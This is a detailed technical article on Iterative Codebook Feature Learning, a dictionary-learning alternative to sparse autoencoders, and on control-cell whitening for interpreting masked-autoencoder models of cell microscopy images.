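# Iterative Codebook Feature Learning: an alternative to sparse autoencoders for microscopy models

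## The problem: finding readable features in models of cell images

Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL) is an algorithm for interpreting neural networks. It takes a representation, the vector of numbers a network computes internally for an input, and rewrites it as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Ideally, each component stands for something a person could recognise, such as a cell shape. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to do this decomposition. ICFL replaces one half of that second network with a step-by-step search. Konstantin Donhauser, Kristina Ulicna and five co-authors proposed the algorithm in *Towards Scientific Discovery with Dictionary Learning* (2024) and tried it on models of cell microscopy images.

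Donhauser, of ETH Zürich, and Ulicna, of Valence Labs, are joint first authors. Donhauser did the work as an intern at Valence Labs, the machine-learning research group of the drug-discovery company Recursion. The team first presented the work on 15 December 2024 at the Interpretable AI Workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. An early abstract of *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* mentions only a generic "orthogonal matching pursuit" algorithm, where later versions use the name ICFL. The preprint went up on arXiv on 20 December 2024, with revisions in February and July 2025, and the final paper appeared in July 2025 at ICML, another large conference. In the preprint's abstract (2024), the team states that ICFL and its preprocessing step, a rescaling fitted on unperturbed cells, both improve on a standard sparse autoencoder. In the ICML abstract (2025),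 they present the two as one method and leave the comparison to the body of the paper.

### From cells to vectors

The images come from screening experiments. A researcher grows cells in the small wells of a plate and disturbs the cells in each well, for example with a CRISPR knockout, a small interfering RNA (siRNA) or a small molecule (typically a candidate drug). A CRISPR knockout disables a single gene by cutting its DNA. An siRNA destroys the messenger RNA copied from a gene, which may silence the gene only partially and often affects other genes as well. The researcher then stains the cells with fluorescent dyes, following a protocol called Cell Painting, and photographs them in six channels that show structures such as the nucleus, the mitochondria and the actin skeleton. If a compound changes cells in the same way as the loss of a certain gene, that is a clue to what the compound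 does.

Biologists used to compare cell images using predefined measurements, such as descriptors of texture and shape. In a post on deep learning for microscopy, Valence Labs notes that images may contain real, reproducible patterns that no conventional descriptor encodes. Researchers have therefore turned to models that learn their own representation of the images.

The cell-image models are masked autoencoders. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design for ordinary photographs. Training requires no labels. It hides most of an image, for example 75% of its patches. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a much smaller decoder tries to rebuild the missing pixels. *Masked Autoencoders for Microscopy are Scalable Learners of Cellular Biology* (Kraus, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to six-channel cell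 images. Its models recalled known biological relationships up to 11.5% better, in relative terms, than weakly supervised classifiers.

Donhauser and colleagues studied two models of this family, both trained on images of several cell types perturbed by gene knockouts and small molecules. *ViTally Consistent* (Kenyon-Dean, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the architectures, which differ mainly in size.

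| | MAE-L | MAE-G |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 330 million | 1.9 billion |
| Layers in the encoder | 24 | 48 |
| Layer studied | 16 | 33 |
| Numbers per representation | 1,024 | 1,664 |

Both layers sit about two thirds of the way up. The researchers avoided the last layer because they considered the middle of the network more likely to hold the abstract concepts the model uses to solve its task. To choose the exact layer, they used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's representations to test what information those representations hold. They picked the layer where a probe was best at sorting knockouts into 39 groups of functionally related genes.

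Each input is a crop of 256 by 256 pixels, which the model divides into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The encoder produces one vector per patch, and the average of these vectors represents the crop. Most of the tests use a second average, taken over the 36 crops that remain from a well's photograph after the crops at the edges are excluded. Averaging discards information about where things are in the picture. It also mixes cells that responded to the perturbation with cells that did not, and CRISPR usually leaves some cells that did not respond.

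With every perturbation turned into a vector, comparison is easy. Researchers compute the cosine similarity

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and so build maps of which genes resemble which. Donhauser and colleagues object that this collapses more than a thousand numbers into one score. Suppose perturbation A makes cells both elongated and crowded, B only elongates them and C only crowds them. If elongation and crowding are perpendicular directions of equal strength, A has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with B and of 0.71 with C. The scores are identical, and the reasons behind them have nothing in common. A biologist would want the reasons.

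### Superposition and dictionary learning

Reading the vector entry by entry is unlikely to reveal the reasons, because each of its 1,664 numbers tends to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network encodes many more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept a direction in the space of representations instead of its own neuron.

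A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three concepts as arrows at 120 degrees to each other. If only one concept is present, the vector lies along its arrow, which identifies the concept. If all three are present in equal strength, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero. So a space can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are present at once. A space of 1,664 dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, and the same condition applies.

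Written out, the hypothesis is that the representation $x$, with $d$ entries, satisfies

$$x \approx Wz = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m W_m, \qquad \|z\|_0 \ll d.$$

The matrix $W$ is the dictionary, or codebook. Each of its $M$ columns $W_m$ is a feature direction, and the feature $z_m$ is the coefficient that sets how much of that direction goes into $x$. The sparsity $\|z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero features, and it has to be small. Donhauser and colleagues use $M = 8{,}192$, about five times the width of MAE-G, and allow at most 100 non-zero features by default.

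Estimating $W$ and $z$ together from a set of representations is called dictionary learning. The method predates the current interest in language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse codes on natural images in the 1990s. Because the dictionary has more columns than $x$ has entries, there are generally infinitely many ways to reconstruct a given $x$ exactly. Sparsity narrows the choice, but it is an assumption about how the network stores information, and a good fit does not prove it.

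### The TopK sparse autoencoder and its dead features

ICFL's main competitor is the TopK sparse autoencoder (TopK SAE), which Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, studied on language models. It has two layers:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the representation and computes all 8,192 scores in one pass. TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the dictionary, then adds up the chosen feature directions to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. (Donhauser and colleagues print the encoder as $W_{\text{enc}}x - b_{\text{pre}}$. This looks like a slip, since the first term has 8,192 entries and the second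 has only as many as $x$.) Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimise the squared error over all the inputs,

$$L = \sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2.$$

There is no need for a separate penalty to keep $z$ sparse, because $K$ fixes the sparsity directly.

The weak point is that some features drop out of use. The gradient of the loss with respect to one feature direction shows why:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{dec},m}} = -2\sum_i z_{im}\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i).$$

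If feature $m$ is zero for every input in the batch, the sum is zero and the direction doesn't change. The feature's row in the encoder gets no gradient either, because gradients flow only through the scores that TopK keeps. A feature that has fallen out of the top 100 for practically every input therefore cannot improve, while the selected features keep improving. It becomes active again only if a change elsewhere, such as in the shared offset, raises its score.

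Such a feature is called dead. Donhauser and colleagues count a feature as dead if it was active on fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs over the last 1,000 training steps. They train on batches of 8,192 crops, so this comes to fewer than about 82 activations in 8.2 million inputs. If a TopK SAE with $K = 100$ and 8,192 features spread its activations evenly, each feature would be active 100,000 times over the same inputs. The threshold is therefore lenient, and a feature that falls below it contributes almost nothing. Dead features waste capacity, so a dictionary with 8,192 columns is effectively small if most of them are dead.

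To revive dead features, Gao and colleagues add a second term to the loss. They flag a feature as dead once it has not activated for some number of inputs, typically 10 million. The auxiliary term takes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ left by the main reconstruction, reconstructs it as $\hat{e}$ using only the highest-scoring dead features (typically 512), and penalises $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ with a small weight, typically 1/32. This gives dead features a gradient again and adds about 10% more computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the method to autoencoders that span several layers of a network. However, in experiments on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found dead features in two newer TopK variants when few features could be active at once, even with the auxiliary term. Many of these features still fired occasionally, which the paper interprets as a sign that training had settled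 into a poor solution. ICFL has no trained encoder, and Donhauser and colleagues present the scarcity of dead features as one of its main attractions.

### Would it work where nobody knows what to look for?

By 2024 sparse autoencoders had found readable features in several models, the best known being a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's language models. Donhauser and colleagues noticed that these models were trained on text, or on images paired with text, and that the subject matter was text, games or everyday photographs, which people already understand. The method might find readable features only where the training data already contained human concepts, or where the person looking knows what to expect. They therefore asked whether it would also work on a model trained without supervision, on images in which even experts struggle to see the differences.

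The paper describes earlier work slightly too broadly. Its references include Gorton's 2024 work on InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on category labels without any text. But category labels are human concepts too, so the worry still applies.

It is also hard to test whether features reveal unknown concepts. Showing that a feature means something requires a label to compare it with, and the available labels (the cell type, the gene knocked out, the experimental batch) are things the experimenters already know. They can check whether features learned without those labels still correspond to them. Success would make the discovery of unknown concepts more plausible, but would not demonstrate it. Later work on medical images is in a similar position, because radiologists already know well what CT scans show. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*,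 Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on representations of 909,873 CT and MRI images and recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance on downstream tasks from 10 features.

A more basic doubt concerns the directions themselves. A direction might correlate with a gene knockout merely as a by-product of some complicated non-linear code, in which case a dictionary of directions would describe the model only superficially. In an appendix, Donhauser and colleagues offer some evidence against this. It rests on a quirk of masked autoencoders: the encoder is wider than the decoder. In MAE-G a projection matrix squeezes 1,664 numbers into 512 on the way from one to the other. Any representation therefore splits into two parts,

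$$x = x_{\text{row}} + x_{\text{null}}.$$

The first part lies in the row space of the projection, the 512 dimensions that reach the decoder. The second lies in the null space, the remaining 1,152 dimensions, which the projection discards. The split also makes sense at earlier layers, because the layers of such models share roughly the same coordinates; the decoder could produce recognisable images from intermediate-layer vectors.

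They then trained linear probes on each part, layer by layer. Probes on the null-space part did as well as probes on the whole vector. Probes on the row-space part did clearly worse, and worse even than probes on 512 randomly chosen dimensions. So the information about genetic perturbations is easiest to read from the part of the vector that never reaches the decoder and is used only in the encoder's computation. They interpret this as consistent with the view that the model represents abstract concepts as linear directions and uses them to process an image.

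The random subspace is a good control, since it rules out the explanation that the row space does badly just because it is small. The null space has no such control. It makes up more than two thirds of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size might match the whole vector as well. The better supported finding is therefore that the row space, the part devoted to rebuilding pixels, contains little biological information. A probe can only establish that information is available in linear form. Testing whether later layers use it requires interventions, which change a representation along a direction and measure the effect on the output. The paper acknowledges that such evidence exists for language models but is scarce for masked autoencoders. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about vision models in general, noting that a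 feature may have no influence on what the model does even if the images that activate it most strongly look alike.

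## How ICFL finds and learns features

ICFL training alternates between searching for features and updating the dictionary. The search finds a few columns of the fixed dictionary that together rebuild each representation, and gradient descent then improves the dictionary while the search results stay fixed. This search replaces the trained encoder of a TopK SAE. Donhauser and colleagues adapted it from matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993.

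### The search

The search takes a representation $x$, the dictionary $W_{\text{dec}}$, the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, the number $L$ of columns to pick in each round, and the number $J$ of rounds. It subtracts the offset to get the first residual, $x^{(1)} = x - b_{\text{pre}}$. Each round $t$ then has three steps.

1. Compute the inner product $\langle W_{\text{dec},m},\, x^{(t)}\rangle$ of every column with the residual, and pick the $L$ columns with the largest values.
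2. Fit coefficients for those columns by least squares: $z^{(t)} = \arg\min_z \|x^{(t)} - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\|_2^2$, where $z$ is zero for all other columns.
3. Subtract the result to get the next residual, $x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} - W_{\text{dec}}\,z^{(t)}$.

After $J$ rounds, the features are the sum $z = \sum_{t=1}^{J} z^{(t)}$. The defaults are $L = 5$ and $J = 20$, so at most 100 of the 8,192 features are non-zero.

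A least-squares fit leaves a residual that is perpendicular to all five columns it used. Those columns score zero at the start of the next round, so the search picks others. A later round can pick them again, because subtracting the second round's columns may leave a residual that is no longer perpendicular to a column from the first. ICFL then adds the repeated column's coefficients together, so the result can have fewer distinct columns than the maximum of 100. The error never grows from one round to the next, since setting all five new coefficients to zero would leave it unchanged.

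### Why the rounds matter

Suppose a dictionary has three columns, $(1,0,0)$, $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and we want to rebuild $x = (1, 0.2, 0.5)$ from two of them. The columns' inner products with $x$ are 1, 0.92 and 0.5. Choosing the top two at once gives the first and second columns, which overlap heavily. Both are zero in the third coordinate, so the squared error is at least $0.5^2 = 0.25$ whatever the coefficients.

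Now suppose we choose columns one at a time. The first column has the highest score, so we choose it with coefficient 1, leaving the residual $(0, 0.2, 0.5)$. The second column's score then drops from 0.92 to 0.12, because most of it came from overlap with the first column. The third column still scores 0.5, so we choose it next, and the remaining squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

ICFL makes the bad choice if it selects two columns in one round, and the good choice if it selects one column in each of two rounds. By default, it selects five columns in each of 20 rounds. Some columns in a round may well overlap, but the other 19 rounds can pick up what that round missed. The ablations in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* vary the total number of features but do not compare different splits of the same total, such as 20 rounds of five and five rounds of 20, so it is unclear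 how many rounds ICFL needs.

The example is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders. The one-shot method above scores each column by its inner product with $x$, whereas a trained SAE encoder has a separate row of weights for each feature and need not behave like this. With the rows $(1, -\tfrac{4}{3}, 0)$, $(0, \tfrac{5}{3}, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, the scores would be 0.73, 0.33 and 0.5, and TopK would keep the first and third columns after all. (The squared error would be 0.11 instead of 0.04, because the encoder's scores double as coefficients and 0.73 is too low for a column that no longer has the second one's help.)

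But these rows form the inverse of the dictionary, which exists only because the example has as many columns as dimensions. A dictionary with 8,192 columns in 1,664 dimensions has no such inverse, because the 8,192 scores are linear functions of the same 1,664 numbers and cannot vary independently.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved this formally in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. An encoder made of one linear layer and a fixed non-linearity cannot recover every possible combination of features when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active at once, even if the features are sparse enough for an ideal method to recover them. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap. The encoder is fast because it learns one general rule in advance instead of solving a new problem for each input, but this makes it less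 accurate. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) applies the same reasoning to vision models and includes TopK among the affected encoders.

In O'Neill and colleagues' tests on artificial data, with 16 features represented in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, an iterative method matched the true features more than 10% better than an SAE did. However, the theorem is a worst-case result covering all sparse combinations, and real data may contain only the easy ones. The theorem also doesn't show that ICFL closes the gap. Finding the best set of columns is NP-hard, and a greedy search like ICFL's can pick a column early that turns out to be a poor choice.

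### Learning the dictionary

Once the search has produced features for a batch of inputs, gradient descent adjusts the dictionary and the offset to reduce the same squared error as in a TopK SAE. It treats the features as constants, and no gradient has to pass through the search because the search has no parameters of its own. Donhauser and colleagues trained on 40 million crops for 300,000 steps, with 8,192 crops per step and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. This amounts to about 61 passes through the data.

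As in a TopK SAE, an unused column gets no gradient. But ICFL selects columns by comparing them directly with the residual, rather than by the score of a separate encoder row. It does this twenty times per input, with a different residual each time. The early rounds remove the dominant directions, so later rounds can select a column that has little to do with the main content of the image. Any selected column with a nonzero coefficient contributes to the reconstruction and receives a gradient.

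To keep receiving updates, a column must align with some input and rank among the top five in at least one round. Donhauser and colleagues conclude that alignment alone is enough, which is slightly too strong. A column outside the top five in every round stays unchanged until other columns or the offset change enough for it to rank among them.

O'Neill and colleagues provide some outside evidence from GPT-2, a small language model, on which they compared an SAE with an iterative method that takes 100 optimisation steps per batch. The iterative method had no dead features, compared with 11% for the SAE. However, its coefficients were never exactly zero, only extremely small, so every column necessarily received some gradient. Its features were also no easier to interpret. When a language model wrote explanations of the features and a second copy used them to predict where each feature would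 be active, both methods had a median F1 score of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An encoder with one extra hidden layer reached 0.83, although 22% of its features were dead. Evidently, a method can have few dead features without having more readable ones, and the reverse. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned the iterative method well.

Every 100 steps, ICFL's training also checks for near-duplicate columns, defined as pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (an angle of less than about 26 degrees), and replaces one column of each pair with a random direction. Without these replacements, several columns might converge on the same direction, a problem known as feature collapse. A random restart takes less computation than pushing the two columns apart until they just satisfy the limit, and in a space with more than a thousand dimensions, the new direction is almost certain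 to be far from every existing column. The overlapping columns in the example above have a similarity of 0.8, so ICFL would keep both.

Under this rule, if a model stores two concepts at an angle of 20 degrees, ICFL cannot keep a separate column for each. That might matter for genes whose loss changes cells in nearly the same way. The resets also make it harder to explain why ICFL has few dead features. They do not target dead columns, but they may reset a dead column that happens to be one of a pair. Donhauser and colleagues do not report a run without resets.

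Long columns have an advantage in the selection because an inner product grows with the length of the column. The least-squares fit can make up for a short column with a larger coefficient, but the selection step cannot. Matching pursuit normally avoids this problem by scaling all columns to length 1. The description of ICFL mentions such a step only for the representations, not for the dictionary. The columns start from PyTorch's standard initialisation, which makes them considerably shorter than 1. If the random replacements have length 1, they have an initial advantage in the selection.

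### Differences from its two parents

ICFL takes its learned dictionary from sparse autoencoders and its search from orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a refinement of matching pursuit.

| | TopK SAE | ICFL | Classical OMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Learned | Learned | Given in advance |
| Score of a column | From a trained encoder | Inner product with the residual | Absolute inner product with the residual |
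| Columns chosen at a time | All 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Coefficients | The encoder's scores | Least squares on the 5 new columns | Least squares on all columns chosen so far |

The coefficients in ICFL can be negative. In a TopK SAE they are practically always positive, because the 100 largest of 8,192 scores will almost never include a negative one. A negative coefficient arises in ICFL if, for example, $x$ is changed to $(1, -0.2, 0.5)$ and the search chooses two columns at once. The second column still has a positive inner product with $x$, 0.68, and the search still picks it together with the first. But the best fit is now 1.27 times the first column minus 0.33 times the second, so the second column corrects the first. This makes ICFL's features harder to read than an SAE's, because a non-zero feature may mean that an image contains the concept, or that the feature's column is cancelling part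 of another one.

Although Donhauser and colleagues call the search "Batched-OMP", it also differs from OMP in more than speed. OMP selects columns by the absolute value of their inner product with the residual. If the residual is $(0, 0, -0.5)$, OMP picks the third column with a coefficient of $-0.5$, which reduces the residual to zero. The ICFL search, as printed, ranks that column last because its inner product is negative. It needs another column that points the opposite way, and a dictionary of 8,192 columns is large enough to include one.

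Whenever OMP adds a column, it also refits the coefficients of all the columns it has already chosen. Its residual is therefore perpendicular to every chosen column, and it never picks the same column twice. ICFL does not update earlier coefficients, so its final coefficients generally do not minimize the error for the columns it has selected. A final least-squares fit on all 100 columns would reduce the error or leave it unchanged, but it would require solving a much larger system of equations.

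### The cost of twenty rounds

A TopK encoder compares the input with its 8,192 rows once. For MAE-G, with 1,664 numbers per representation, that takes about 13.6 million multiplications. ICFL compares the residual with all its columns in each of twenty rounds, which takes about 273 million multiplications, and also solves twenty small least-squares problems. It picks five columns per round because OMP, which picks one at a time, is slow when it has to find many features and would need a hundred rounds here.

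Donhauser and colleagues call their variant efficient but give no running times or link to code. The multiplication count probably overstates the computation needed, because one could compute the inner products between all pairs of columns once per training step. The scores could then be updated after each round without recomputing them from the full residual. With 8,192 columns and batches of 8,192 inputs, computing these products takes as many multiplications as one encoder pass over the batch, so the whole search would need roughly two passes' worth instead of twenty. But the rounds have to run one after another, which is inefficient on graphics processors.

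In this application, either version of the search adds little computation. Running a single crop through MAE-G up to layer 33 takes more than a trillion multiplications, by a rough estimate from the model's size. Even the plain version of the search, repeated 61 times during training, adds only about 1% to that. The search would take up a much larger share of the computation if it had to find features for each of the 1,024 patches instead of just their average. Interpretability work on language models usually does the equivalent, with one representation for every token.

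### Related methods

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) also used codebooks in *Codebook Features*, inserting them into the layers of a language model and retraining the model to work with them. At each codebook, the model replaces its internal vector with the unweighted sum of the $k$ codes most similar to it by cosine similarity, chosen all at once. As in ICFL, only the chosen codes receive gradients. ICFL, however, leaves the network unchanged, which makes it suitable for studying an existing model.

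One advantage of changing the network is that the codes become part of its computation, so researchers can test directly what they do. In a small model trained on sequences from a 100-state machine, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for one state with those for another, and the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. When they kept the language model fixed and trained only the codebooks to reconstruct its vectors, performance was significantly worse. Donhauser and colleagues cite this work only in an appendix, when discussing which part of a layer to analyse.

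The method most similar to ICFL is the Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced in June 2025, six months after the ICFL preprint. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested it on handwritten digits. At each step, MP-SAE picks the column with the largest inner product with the residual and uses that inner product as the coefficient. Because the columns have length 1, this gives the best fit possible with a single column. MP-SAE has no separate encoder, which halves the number of parameters. Neither MP-SAE paper cites ICFL, and the final version of the ICFL paper does not cite MP-SAE, so the two groups seem to have arrived at the idea independently.

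The MP-SAE team also had a different motivation. They wanted to capture hierarchies of concepts, in which a specific concept appears only together with a more general one. They built an artificial tree of 20 concepts and varied the similarity between concepts on the same level. At similarities of 0 and 0.3, MP-SAE recovered the whole structure, while ordinary SAEs tended to merge specific concepts with their parents. At 0.9, MP-SAE kept the hierarchy but lost the similarities within a level.

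On four large vision models, MP-SAE reconstructed representations better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features. Users could also change that number after training. Running MP-SAE for more steps always reduced the error, whereas a TopK SAE often got worse when it used more features than it had trained with. *From Flat to Hierarchical* nevertheless presents MP-SAE as a tool for a particular kind of structure, not a generally better design.

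Costa and colleagues point out that one-shot selection has guarantees only if the dictionary's columns overlap little. In the digit experiments, MP-SAE learned a dictionary with more overlap than the SAEs did, but the columns it combined for any one image overlapped less. This suggests that a pursuit method can work with similar columns and even benefit from them, so ICFL's ban on similarities above 0.9 seems worth testing.

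Later evidence on pursuit encoders is less favourable. *SynthSAEBench* provides artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions to test whether a method finds them. On this benchmark, Matching Pursuit SAEs achieved better reconstruction without learning the true features. When features share a space, each representation has small accidental components along many unrelated directions, and an encoder that repeatedly fits the residual can use these components to lower the error. On language models, Matching Pursuit SAEs also reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench, a suite of tests of feature quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built SynthSAEBench, suspect that such fitting is why the simple linear encoder has been so hard to beat despite its theoretical limits.

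They did not test ICFL, and its random resets and batches of five might change the outcome. But its least-squares fit gives it more freedom than MP-SAE has to exploit such accidents. A lower reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that ICFL has found better features, and most of the evidence has to come from tests against biological labels.

Pursuit encoders have since appeared regularly in comparisons of SAE designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, includes Matching Pursuit among its five architectures. Imaging researchers have mostly stayed with sparse autoencoders. Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *CytoSAE*, trained one on more than 40,000 images of single blood cells, and Wesp and colleagues did the same for CT and MRI scans. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*,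 list the ICFL paper among the work closest to their aims, but for their study of fish and butterfly anatomy they used a standard SAE and compared it with TopK and Matryoshka variants, not with ICFL.

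## Whitening with control cells

ICFL and TopK SAEs both learn features by reducing the squared reconstruction error. Most of that error lies along the directions in which representations vary most, so the first features tend to capture those directions. In cell images, much of this variation occurs in every experiment. For example, cells in any well are at different stages of the cell cycle, whichever gene was knocked out. A dictionary trained on raw representations may therefore use many of its 100 active features to describe ordinary cells.

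The cells in the control wells were untreated, so they show ordinary variation. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser et al.) uses them to rescale all representations before training a dictionary, a step called PCA whitening.

### The procedure

The first step is to collect representations of unperturbed HUVEC cells, a type of human cell that lines the vein of the umbilical cord, and to compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix factors as $\Sigma = EDE^\top$. The columns of $E$ are the principal axes, a set of perpendicular directions along which the control data are uncorrelated, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance along each axis. The whitening matrix is

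$$P = D^{-1/2}E^\top.$$

Multiplying by $E^\top$ rotates a vector onto the principal axes, and $D^{-1/2}$ then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. (The paper writes $W$ for both this matrix and the dictionary; the letter $P$ keeps them apart.) Every representation, perturbed or not, goes through the same transformation and is then scaled to unit length:

$$\tilde{x} = P(x-\mu), \qquad x_{\text{input}} = \frac{\tilde{x}}{\|\tilde{x}\|}.$$

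Before they are scaled to unit length, the whitened controls have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The perturbed cells generally do not, and the dictionary should capture this difference.

Suppose control cells have a standard deviation of 10 on one axis and 1 on another, and a knockout shifts cells by 2 on both. The shift is small compared with the normal spread on the first axis, but twice the normal spread on the second. Whitening divides the coordinates by 10 and 1, so the shifts become 0.2 and 2.

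If the knockout leaves the spread unchanged, the average squared distance of the perturbed cells from the control mean is $10^2 + 2^2 = 104$ on the first axis and $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ on the second. The first axis accounts for 95% of the total squared distance to reconstruct. After whitening, the averages are 1.04 and 5, and the second axis accounts for 83%. A dictionary with only one feature would use it for the first axis before whitening and for the second axis afterwards.

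Leaving aside the scaling to unit length, training on whitened data amounts to changing the loss:

$$\|P(x-\hat{x})\|_2^2 = (x-\hat{x})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\hat{x}).$$

An error along a principal axis now counts in inverse proportion to the variance of the controls on that axis.

Scaling to unit length gives every crop the same weight in the loss. It also discards the overall strength of an effect, so mild and severe versions of the same change become identical if their vectors differ only in length.

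### What the controls can and cannot teach

Donhauser and colleagues call the control data a form of weak supervision. Whitening uses only the fact that the cells in certain wells were not perturbed, which is already recorded in the plate layout. Full supervision would also use labels for the gene each knockout disabled. The controls show which variation to play down, but the dictionary still has to capture the rest without gene or cell-type labels.

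The controls are all HUVEC cells, although the training images cover several cell types. Because the controls don't vary by cell type, whitening should not shrink the differences between cell types. This may partly explain why the paper found more features that were highly selective for cell type than for any other kind of label.

Whitening also shrinks some nuisance variation, such as differences in reagents or imaging between experimental batches, but cannot remove it. If the control cells of two batches are centred at $-10$ and $+10$ on some axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within each batch, the pooled controls have a standard deviation of about 10. After whitening, the batches are centred at about $-1$ and $+1$, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 within each, so the gap between them is still 20 times the standard deviation within a batch. Because whitening is an invertible linear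 map, a linear classifier can still separate any two groups it could separate before.

Even with whitening, 77 of the 8,192 features had an average selectivity above 0.2 for at least one of 272 experimental batches, and 11 also passed a stricter threshold. Average selectivity is the share of images with a label on which the feature is active, minus the share of all other images on which it is active. About half as many features passed the 0.2 threshold for groups of functionally related genes, although there were also only a seventh as many gene groups as batches. In the tests on perturbations, Donhauser and colleagues trained and tested their linear probes on separate experiments, so that a probe could not score well merely by detecting a batch. But someone browsing the features for new biology would still have to check whether a promising one is just tracking a batch.

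### Earlier use in microscopy

The whitening step comes from typical variation normalization (TVN), which Ando, McLean and Berndl (2017) of Google introduced in *Improving Phenotypic Measurements in High-Content Imaging Screens*. Their network had been trained on about 100 million consumer photographs and no cell images, so they adapted its representations to cells by whitening them using the control wells, keeping all the axes. They then applied correlation alignment, which matches the covariance of each batch's controls to that of the whole experiment's controls. Donhauser and colleagues describe only the whitening.

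Ando and colleagues tested TVN on 103 drug treatments of breast cancer cells by checking whether each treatment's nearest neighbor had the same mechanism of action. It did in 96% of cases when they excluded matches to the same compound, and in 95% when they also excluded matches within the same batch. The best earlier method fell from 94% to 77% under the stricter rule. The two methods used different networks as well as different normalization, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of whitening.

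*Masked Autoencoders for Microscopy are Scalable Learners of Cellular Biology* and *ViTally Consistent*, which Donhauser co-authored, later used similar whitening on controls to improve the representations of masked autoencoders for cell images. Whitening on controls was therefore an established step for this family of models by the time of ICFL. ICFL was new in applying it before learning a dictionary.

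Microscopy researchers have justified whitening in different ways. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) treats it as a correction for batch effects, which assumes that variation among control wells is purely technical. Donhauser and colleagues intend it to reduce biological variation, such as that from the cell cycle. Ando and colleagues intended it to reduce both kinds. Whitening shrinks whatever varies strongly among the controls, whether the source is technical or biological.

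Researchers most concerned with batch effects usually add a further correction after whitening on controls. *Correcting Nuisance Variation using Wasserstein Distance* (2017) applies its own method, and *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) applies Harmony, a batch-correction algorithm.

### The effect on biological signal

To measure what whitening contributes, Donhauser and colleagues trained ICFL and a TopK SAE with and without it. They then fitted linear probes to the reconstructions to see how much biological information had survived. For both methods, the probes were clearly less accurate without whitening. On the 39 groups of related genes, allowing more active features also improved accuracy, but by less than whitening did.

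Whitening is invertible, so the full representation contains practically the same linear information with or without it. The drop must therefore come mainly from what the dictionary leaves out of its reconstruction. Without whitening, the dictionary uses its limited number of features to represent variation that doesn't help distinguish perturbations.

Yet the reconstructions had higher cosine similarity to the originals without whitening. Donhauser and colleagues had expected this, because whitening makes representations denser. For unperturbed cells in MAE-G, all 1,664 axes have the same variance after whitening, so any fixed set of 100 axes accounts for only 6% of the total variance. In raw data, a few axes can account for most of it. The two similarities are not strictly comparable because the data are scaled differently, but a dictionary can evidently reconstruct its input better while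 preserving less of the biology. Whitening also increased the number of dead features in both methods.

The ablation provides little evidence about other cell types, because every probe task except distinguishing cell types used HUVEC cells, the same type as the controls. Whitening fitted on HUVEC cells might work less well for a knockout in liver cells, for example, whose normal variation could run along different axes.

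### Amplified noise and lost effects

Whitening enlarges every axis on which the controls barely vary, and some of those axes may contain only noise. If the controls have a standard deviation of 0.01 on an axis, a random shift of 0.02 becomes a shift of 2 after whitening, as large as the real effect in the earlier example. The smallest variances are also hard to estimate accurately. The covariance matrix for MAE-G has almost 1.4 million distinct entries, and estimating it well takes many control images. A common safeguard is to add a small constant to each variance before taking the square root. The description of ICFL includes neither such a constant nor the number of control images.

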